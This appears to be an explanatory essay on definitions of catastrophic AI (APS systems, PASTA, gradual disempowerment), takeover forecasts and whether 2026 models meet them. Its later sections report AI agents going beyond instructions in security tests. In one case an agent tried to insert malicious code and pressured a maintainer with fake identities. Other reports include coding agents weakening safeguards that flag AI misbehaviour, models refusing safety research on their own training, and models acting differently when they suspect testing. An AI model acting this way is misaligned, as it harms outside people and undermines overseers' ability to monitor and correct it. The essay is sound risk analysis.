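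PASTA falls between these approaches. It identifies automated research as a possible cause of disaster but leaves out how people would lose control of the results. It also excludes AI that can do only one dangerous part of science, such as a system that could design deadly viruses but couldn't do physics.

### Catastrophe without power-seeking AI

The APS definition leaves out AI that doesn't plan for itself, but such a system can still be dangerous if people do the planning. For example, an intelligence agency could have an AI that is superhuman at hacking and propaganda but doesn't plan beyond its current task. Officials could choose its targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and use it to seize power. People also supplied the strategy for Stuxnet, the program the United States used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

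The officials and the AI together have all three APS properties, but they aren't an APS system, because Carlsmith counts agents that consist largely of people, such as nations and companies, as human. There is a good practical reason to separate the two dangers. Conspirators have to communicate with their AI, which might expose them, and they can direct only a limited number of systems at once. Police and courts also have long experience of dealing with conspirators. An AI that made its own plans wouldn't need this communication, and nobody has much experience of dealing with one. But the separation means that a world without APS systems could still be very dangerous.

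The other main route that Carlsmith leaves out is the gradual handover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people willing to serve in the police.

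If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Once people are no longer necessary, organisations have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore what their citizens want.

People might at first grow richer while they lost influence. Later, businesses run by AI might outbid them for land and energy, until many people struggled to afford food. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, likewise treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single AI or event to blame. It also lists the AI's competence as variable, so this danger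 is hard to capture with any definition based on a level of ability.

Still, Carlsmith's argument excludes the gradual handover mainly through its fourth premise, in which systems seek power because of problems with their objectives. His definition of an APS system could cover many of the systems involved, since an AI that ran a company better than any human would probably plan and understand power. Someone could therefore keep his definition and add a separate argument about competition.

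#### Would well-behaved AI let this happen?

The story might not need misaligned AI. An AI that served its company's owners would warn them that the oxygen was running out and try to make a deal with rival companies, unless they had told it to stop consulting them. They might have done so because companies whose boards insisted on regular meetings were losing to faster ones. Each board might wish that all the companies would slow down, but be unable to slow down first without falling behind. In that case the main failure would be the lack of an agreement between the companies.

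Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would do little if competition kept pushing all the others in the same direction. Critch compares this process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. He thinks people should both give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reduce the competitive pressure. Someone who thought only about the features of individual systems might never consider the second measure.

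#### Would people notice in time?

Carlsmith replies to worries of this kind in his 2021 report. AI that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, he argues, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people decide to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential.

This reply is strong when the danger is an accident. If a faulty program poisons a city's water, people will find out and switch it off. The reply is weaker against a gradual handover, because people would keep giving the systems more power. Although the AI might not resist correction, the people who profited from it would. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. The economy might also be booming by every usual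 measure, which would make it harder to persuade anyone that something was wrong.

Some remedies could make matters worse. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely for that income on governments that no longer needed them.

Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios underestimate people by including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. A society losing control of its future would probably produce protest movements, new political parties and serious conflict. People might react long before the AI arrived, just as customers who hear a rumour that their bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such a sudden social upheaval a "social singularity".

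The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests. They argue that AI would weaken all of these, because a company could replace strikers with AI and automated security forces would not refuse orders. But Jedlička is right that people would have most of their leverage early on, and a smooth loss of power seems less likely if they can see it coming. Resistance might still fail, since a country that gave up the benefits of AI alone might fall behind those that didn't, so people would have to resist in many countries at once.

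Prepotence is little help with this question because it concerns only what people could do if they all agreed, not whether they would agree in time.

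## Did the new definitions change arguments and forecasts?

Carlsmith set out his argument so that readers could assign a probability to each step. Invited reviewers, professional forecasters and the forecasting team Samotsvety all read his report and gave their own estimates. Most of the reviewers and professional forecasters thought that APS systems would probably be feasible by 2070, but they disagreed greatly about what would happen after that.

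### Carlsmith's own numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith gave these probabilities for his six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Multiplied together, they give the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022 he had raised this total from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but left the report's six figures unchanged. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as very tentative, and said his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

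Carlsmith based his 65 percent estimate for APS systems on forecasts that used older definitions and on his own judgement, rather than on evidence specific to APS systems. He cited a model that gave transformative AI more than a 65 percent chance by 2070, a public forecasting site whose users expected AGI around 2038, and a survey of experts about HLMI. He told readers who preferred a different milestone to use it.

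### What the superforecasters thought

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Open Philanthropy funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have them review Carlsmith's report and estimate the same probabilities. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with AI expertise, answered alone in September 2022. They then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

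| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Their power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
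| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three rows together a probability of 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Once the trillion dollars of damage was included, the estimates were close, at about 10 percent for the superforecasters and 14 percent for Carlsmith. They disagreed most about whether such damage would grow into a permanent loss of power, which Carlsmith considered eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

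Some of that gap may come from the low bar for counting as an APS system, which makes such systems more likely to be feasible but less likely to cause a loss of power. The forecasts would differ in this way if the superforecasters had weaker systems in mind than Carlsmith did. But they would also differ in this way if the superforecasters had more confidence in people's ability to fight back, and we can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

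Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thought that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill matters less.

### Why 80 percent for APS systems but 40 percent for AGI?

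Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters when AGI would exist. Their median probabilities were 12 percent by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. They therefore thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI to be possible by 2070.

The two numbers could be consistent. An APS system has to beat the best humans at only some powerful tasks. The FTX Future Fund, which first proposed the project, used "AGI" for AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that would change the world as profoundly. If Good Judgment used a similar definition, then if AGI existed, people could almost certainly build APS systems too. The two numbers would then imply a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

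The questions also differed in that one was about whether people would be *able* to build APS systems at a reasonable cost, and the other was about whether AGI would *exist*. That probably explains only a little of the gap, because the superforecasters thought people would very likely have strong incentives to build APS systems once they could.

It is less clear that the same people answered both questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviewers to do both, but the final medians include answers from other superforecasters who joined later. The published individual answers cover the six premises but not AGI, so readers can't tell from them whether a typical superforecaster believed both numbers or whether the medians came partly from different people.

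#### Readers who ranked them the other way

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at only 25 percent, because he considered them substantially less likely than human-level AI. He thought strategic awareness required a capacity for long-range planning that would be much harder to build than a language model with human-level abilities. Carlsmith replied that "strategic awareness" refers to the sophistication of a system's models of the world.

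Others besides Aschenbrenner had trouble with strategic awareness. Two other reviewers asked for a clearer account of it, and one superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts for two readings of the term, which Carlsmith had to average. The definition avoids the vagueness of "AGI", but readers must still decide how much a system has to understand about the effects of power to meet the standard of "reasonable accuracy".

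Other readers explained the new term using the old one. *AI probability trees*, a popular summary of the report, calls APS systems "Carlsmith's version of AGI". Someone who starts from that summary might give the same forecast for APS systems and AGI.

#### How much can wording change a forecast?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a survey that followed it. In that survey, AI experts gave a 15 percent chance to transformative AI by 2070, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year. They gave a 5 percent chance to the same growth by 2100 when the question did not call it transformative AI. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any such growth by 2070 would also have happened by 2100.

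Superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers. About 26 percent gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by 2072, and the two extra years can hardly explain the difference.

The 2017 survey that Carlsmith cited contained a similar puzzle. Experts gave a median chance of more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on how the question was put, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. For the full automation of labour by the same year, they gave 3 or 10 percent.

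Forecasts also depend on who makes them and when. In the survey Hadshar describes, run from November 2022 to February 2023, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a median probability of 13 percent. A few months later, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it 40 percent. ChatGPT came out as the survey began, so the later forecasters had more time to see what it could do. But the 27-point difference between the two groups is not much smaller than the 40-point gap between forecasts for APS systems and for AGI.

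The gap most likely exists because APS systems are easier to achieve than AGI and most superforecasters understood this. The direction of the gap makes sense, but its size is not very reliable. A better test would show each person both definitions together and ask how likely AGI would be if APS systems were already feasible.

Even when forecasters are asked about AI's effects, their answers can still be reported as predictions about AGI. Jon Krohn's *Odds of AGI by 2040* (2025) summarises a panel of more than 300 experts, who were asked how large AI's impact would be. Their most common answer for 2040 was level 8 on a scale of technological change. Krohn reported this as a prediction about "AGI", although AI might have such an impact without any system meeting a definition of AGI.

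### Samotsvety's forecasts

Eleven members of Samotsvety made forecasts in 2022 that used all three terms. Most had read at least part of Carlsmith's report, and the team discussed it section by section over several weeks. They combined their forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

| Question | Combined forecast | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
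| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |

These figures estimate different things, so they do not show that one term sounds more alarming than another. Samotsvety mentioned APS systems only to exclude catastrophes that happen before such systems exist, and gave no probability that anyone would build them. The 25 percent includes futures in which APS systems never arrive, while the 38 percent is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. The 38 percent also has no deadline for the catastrophe and includes catastrophes other than a takeover, such as people misusing AI.

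The gap between the forecasts for transformative AI and AGI might have nothing to do with the terms either. Only the question about transformative AI told forecasters to assume that no catastrophe came first. If they meant the same thing by both terms and saw a 10 percent chance of an earlier catastrophe, a forecast of 81 percent for transformative AI would become 73 percent for AGI.

When Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, almost every member gave at least a 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The medians from Good Judgment imply about 0.5 percent. By this rough comparison, two groups of skilled forecasters who had studied the same definition differed at least tenfold.

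The selection of forecasters may explain part of this. Samotsvety recruited partly through social connections, and some members had been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Using the same definition as the rest of the team, the five members who had not been highly involved before joining put the chance of a takeover at 14 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole team.

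### The same total for opposite reasons

Open Philanthropy also invited philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer each put the total risk at 2 percent, though their answers on the premises were almost opposite. The totals from Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected advanced AI around 2030, differed by a factor of about three million.

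| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

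Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thought someone probably would, but expected early warnings and corrections to prevent very large failures. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's remaining answers would imply a risk of about 17 percent, counting any permanent loss of power as a catastrophe. The engineer's would imply about 2.5 percent, so the two, who had seemed to agree, would disagree about how urgently to act.

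Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave almost the same answer about whether APS systems would be feasible. They disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to make the systems safe and whether people could keep control of them. If Open Philanthropy had asked only for an overall probability, readers might have thought Thorstad considered advanced AI impossible. He later developed his doubts about power-seeking into a paper.

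The definition also helped Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner find an assumption that the report had not stated. Aschenbrenner argued that a world full of AI would contain plenty of narrow systems that could defend people against a hostile AI. He pointed out that China and Amazon are powerful and pursue their own interests, yet competition and other institutions keep them in check. Carlsmith answered that humans also compete with each other, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans.

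Carlsmith then asked more specifically whether planning and strategic awareness give a system an advantage at tasks that bring power. If they do, narrow defensive systems may lose to APS systems. If they don't, people can defend themselves without building APS systems and have less reason to build them. This disagreement is much clearer than one about whether "AGI" would be dangerous.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares used his own concept instead of Carlsmith's definition. He considered AI capable of chains of thought long and deep enough to give it access to extremely dangerous technology. He acknowledged that this might move some of his disagreement with Carlsmith from one premise to another. His 95 percent probability of catastrophe if people deploy misaligned systems therefore partly reflects the more frightening systems he had in mind.

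### Do more premises make the risk look smaller?

Soares put the total risk at 77 percent or more, and suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent came largely from the structure of the argument. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to avoid very high probabilities. If they give about 50 percent to each of *n* premises, the total will be close to 1/2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, and Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between them.

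Part of the problem is that people who assume earlier premises are true may not adjust their estimates of later ones enough. In an invented example, civilisation is equally likely to handle new technology well or badly, and each of three failures has a 10 percent chance if it does so well and a 90 percent chance if it does so badly. Each failure then has a 50 percent chance overall, so a careless forecaster might multiply the three chances together and get a 12.5 percent chance that all three happen.

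But one failure is evidence that civilisation handles technology badly. A careful forecaster would give the second failure a probability of 82 percent after seeing the first, and the third 89 percent after seeing both. The probability of all three failures is then 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5 percent, almost three times the answer that ignores this evidence.

Soares also showed that a similar argument could make survival look unlikely. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, so this total was too low. The same problem applies to his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He acknowledges in the report that catastrophe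 could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if systems that do not qualify as APS systems sought power.

He disagreed that splitting an argument into steps always makes the overall probability misleading. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is tiny, and listing the steps helps to show why. He told Soares that the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: powerful AI arrives, making it safe is difficult, and people fail. He thought a good argument should also include as a premise any factor that links the others, such as civilisation's competence.

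Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety who put the total risk at 30 percent, raised a related objection. He argued that the premises lead readers to consider whether a particular system would take over, when lasting safety requires that nobody deploys a system that does. To use invented numbers again, if 30 organisations each had an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that at least one failed would be about 79 percent. Lifland wanted forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a stable, safe situation. Carlsmith agreed that such a situation mattered, but thought that forecasting good outcomes more broadly would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI.

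The superforecasters' totals provide little evidence for or against the bias, because the product of several medians need not match the median of each person's total. Their final overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians, which fits the bias. In the first round, however, the median overall estimate was 0.3 percent, below the 0.9 percent product of the medians.

Individual answers are more informative. At least 12 of the 21 superforecasters gave a total that was the product of their own six answers, so those totals were not an independent check on the answers. Another superforecaster's answers multiplied to 0.4 percent, but their total was 15 percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44 percent, but his total was 65 percent. Soares quickly tried both versions of the argument and got 69 percent with six premises and 77 percent with three.

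These cases suggest that the bias is real for some people. It could easily account for the difference between 44 and 65 percent, but not for most of the difference between Soares and the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of power, whereas Soares thought an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone.

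## Do the AI systems of 2026 fit the definitions?

The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. The best AI systems of late 2026 clearly plan and outperform experts at some tasks that bring power, so they may already qualify as APS systems on a generous reading of the definition. They fall well short of PASTA, and they aren't prepotent because people can still switch them off.

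### Rating systems by judgement

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such features. They grouped agency, planning, strategic awareness and similar traits under the name "Property X", which they kept separate from capability. They compared capability to a country's total power generation and Property X to the carbon emissions of its power stations. A country does serious damage only if both are high. They then rated some well-known systems.

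| System | Property X | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None or low | No agency or long-term planning |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None or low | Only short-term planning, in a narrow domain |
| ChatGPT | Low to medium | No agency or strategic planning, but it might model what users want |
| CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy | Medium | Plans strategically in a restricted domain |
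| Gato, which plays video games and controls a robot arm | High | Plans and has strategic awareness in many separate domains |

Gato's rating is surprising because few people would have considered Gato more dangerous than ChatGPT. It was a fairly small model that learned mostly by imitating recordings of other programs. Matteucci and colleagues credited it with strategic awareness "within each domain", but Carlsmith uses the term to mean an understanding of power over people and the real world. A program that understood a hundred games separately would fail his test for the same reason AlphaGo does.

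Matteucci and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet measure Property X directly, but they expected experts' ratings to agree closely. Even close agreement wouldn't show that the raters had Carlsmith's concept in mind. A single score also combines traits that can change separately. ChatGPT's score reflected some possible awareness and no agency, but within three years companies had given similar models the tools to work alone for hours. Checking each clause separately is more informative.

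### Advanced capability

To have advanced capability, a system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, and it must automate those tasks almost completely.

Persuasion is the best case for saying that the AI systems of 2026 fit the definitions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A chatbot can hold a conversation without human help, so it also automates this task. One conversation brings little power, but a single system could hold millions at once.

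AI can also influence experts who don't realise how much they are following it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. The trial didn't compare the agent with a persuasive human colleague, so it doesn't show that AI beats the best humans at persuasion. But it suggests that people might not notice an AI gaining power this way.

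The evidence on hacking is less conclusive. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on exercises that require breaking into a computer system. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model completed 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

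An attacker might need only one success, so three in ten could be enough, even if it may seem far from full automation. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time, though failed attempts might alert the defenders. A bigger gap in the evidence is that an estimate of how long a person would take doesn't show that the model is better than the best human hackers. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

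In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that no human had managed to prove. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The AI didn't do all the work. In his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. It also isn't obvious that proving theorems brings power, except through its uses in fields such as engineering and hacking.

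A system's skill in one field is also a poor guide to its skill in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the math part of Epoch AI's capabilities index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software part.

#### A task or a job?

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks. Epoch therefore graded the models by the standards it expects of people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent.

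In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

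These failures don't rule out advanced capability, which requires a model to excel at only some powerful tasks. But the test does show that a job can require much more than the tasks in a benchmark. A model may do well at each task and still lack the judgement to decide which ones are worth doing.

Whether current systems have advanced capability depends on how broadly "task" is defined. If one persuasive conversation is a task, some of them probably do. Running a political campaign also involves choosing which voters to approach, managing money and responding to scandals, and the studies of persuasion don't show that AI can do nearly all of this unaided. The stricter reading seems closer to what Carlsmith meant, since his examples are as broad as scientific research and military strategy. He tolerated the imprecision in 2021, when no system was close to meeting the definition. Now two people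 could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These weaknesses count against calling it AGI by his definition, but they matter less to whether it is an APS system.

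### Agentic planning

Current systems meet this condition. Carlsmith defined it broadly enough in 2021 to include MuZero, a program that learned a model of each game it played and used that model to plan moves. He was unsure whether language models met it, since at that time they did little but produce text.

By 2026 language models were carrying out tasks as well as writing text. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude worked out why a software pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Someone who expected Claude to try another repair if the first one failed would be predicting its behavior by treating it as a planner, which is all that Carlsmith's definition requires.

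The length of the tasks that models can complete is further evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people four hours, though it might finish them in minutes.

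METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

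A time horizon measures whether a model succeeds at long tasks, not how it does so. A model might finish a long task through many short reactions, without ever having a plan for the whole. Models' poor judgement about what makes a useful test also suggests that they plan badly where nobody can quickly check the results, but Carlsmith's condition doesn't require the plans to be good.

This makes the condition easy to meet but not very informative. A coding agent that plans well for a day and then stops, with no further aims, is an agentic planner, but it may lack the long-term goals that Carlsmith, in 2024, considered necessary for an AI to attempt a takeover. He had warned in his original report that muddled ideas about agency were among the most likely reasons for such arguments to mislead.

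### Strategic awareness

Strategic awareness requires a system to understand what gaining power would bring and to use that understanding when it plans. Current language models can explain what someone could do with more computing power, or why being switched off would prevent an AI from finishing its work. They learn from human writing, which covers both subjects at length.

Showing that a model uses this knowledge is harder. Some researchers have studied the related idea of situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A model could have situational awareness but know little about power, or understand power in general without realising that a particular conversation is a test.

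*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, and one of the reasons they gave was that the work involved training themselves. If that was the real reason, the models acted on a fact about their own situation. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and a refusal is not an attempt to gain power.

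Stronger evidence came by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was running hacking tests with internet access and some safeguards switched off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the agents' instructions. In the most serious incident, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

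The agent needed another person's approval and tried to get it by social pressure, so its plan depended on some understanding of how to influence people, not only on technical knowledge. This is a small-scale example of the kind of use Carlsmith had in mind.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. A model's answers about an action can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will take that action, so questions alone cannot establish strategic awareness. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may reflect either better behavior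 or greater suspicion.

In October, OpenAI disclosed a similar case in which two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the agents did this because they saw that the safeguards might stop them, they were using strategic awareness. If they took a routine instruction as permission, they may not have considered power at all. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence but was not satisfied with any explanation it had.

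Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving an agent two versions of a task, one in which extra access to a computer network would help and one in which it wouldn't. An agent that tried to get the access in both versions might only be following a habit. If it tried only when the access would help, it was probably planning based on an understanding of what the access would let it do.

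### PASTA

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, which reported how often its agents succeeded without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

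These are success rates for tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much research AI can do. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks in March and they complete 23. By October the researcher has learned which tasks the agents tend to fail and gives them only the other 50. The agents again complete 23, so their success rate has doubled from 23 to 46 percent even though they have done no more work.

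OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, as EconoTimes notes. The change could also have hidden some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the success rate if the agents stayed the same. The agents did run more, averaging 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, according to The Rundown AI. But long running times don't show that the work was good, and interviewees complained of "AI slop".

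Success rates also leave out work that researchers never give to agents, such as deciding what to study. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". In November the company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

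Humans may be doing a smaller share even of the work that depends most on ideas. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

#### Measuring the whole of the work

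Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is closer to what PASTA's definition requires, because it is a share of the company's AI research and development, weighted by how long the work takes people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the measure so the public can follow how far AI is building its own successors.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude judge how far AI had automated each one, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26 percent of internal AI research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home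 (IT之家).

PASTA requires full autonomy in essentially all of the work, so by this measure Anthropic was far from having it even within AI research. Claude's ratings of its own work may be unreliable, but if they are biased in its favour, the true level of automation was even lower.

Even so, AI was already speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, interviews and test results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

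Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, less than a year away. But METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, where AI does best, and progress may be slower where goals are vague. Research could also go almost twice as fast while people still did about half of the work at their old speed, according to the bottleneck arithmetic for PASTA.

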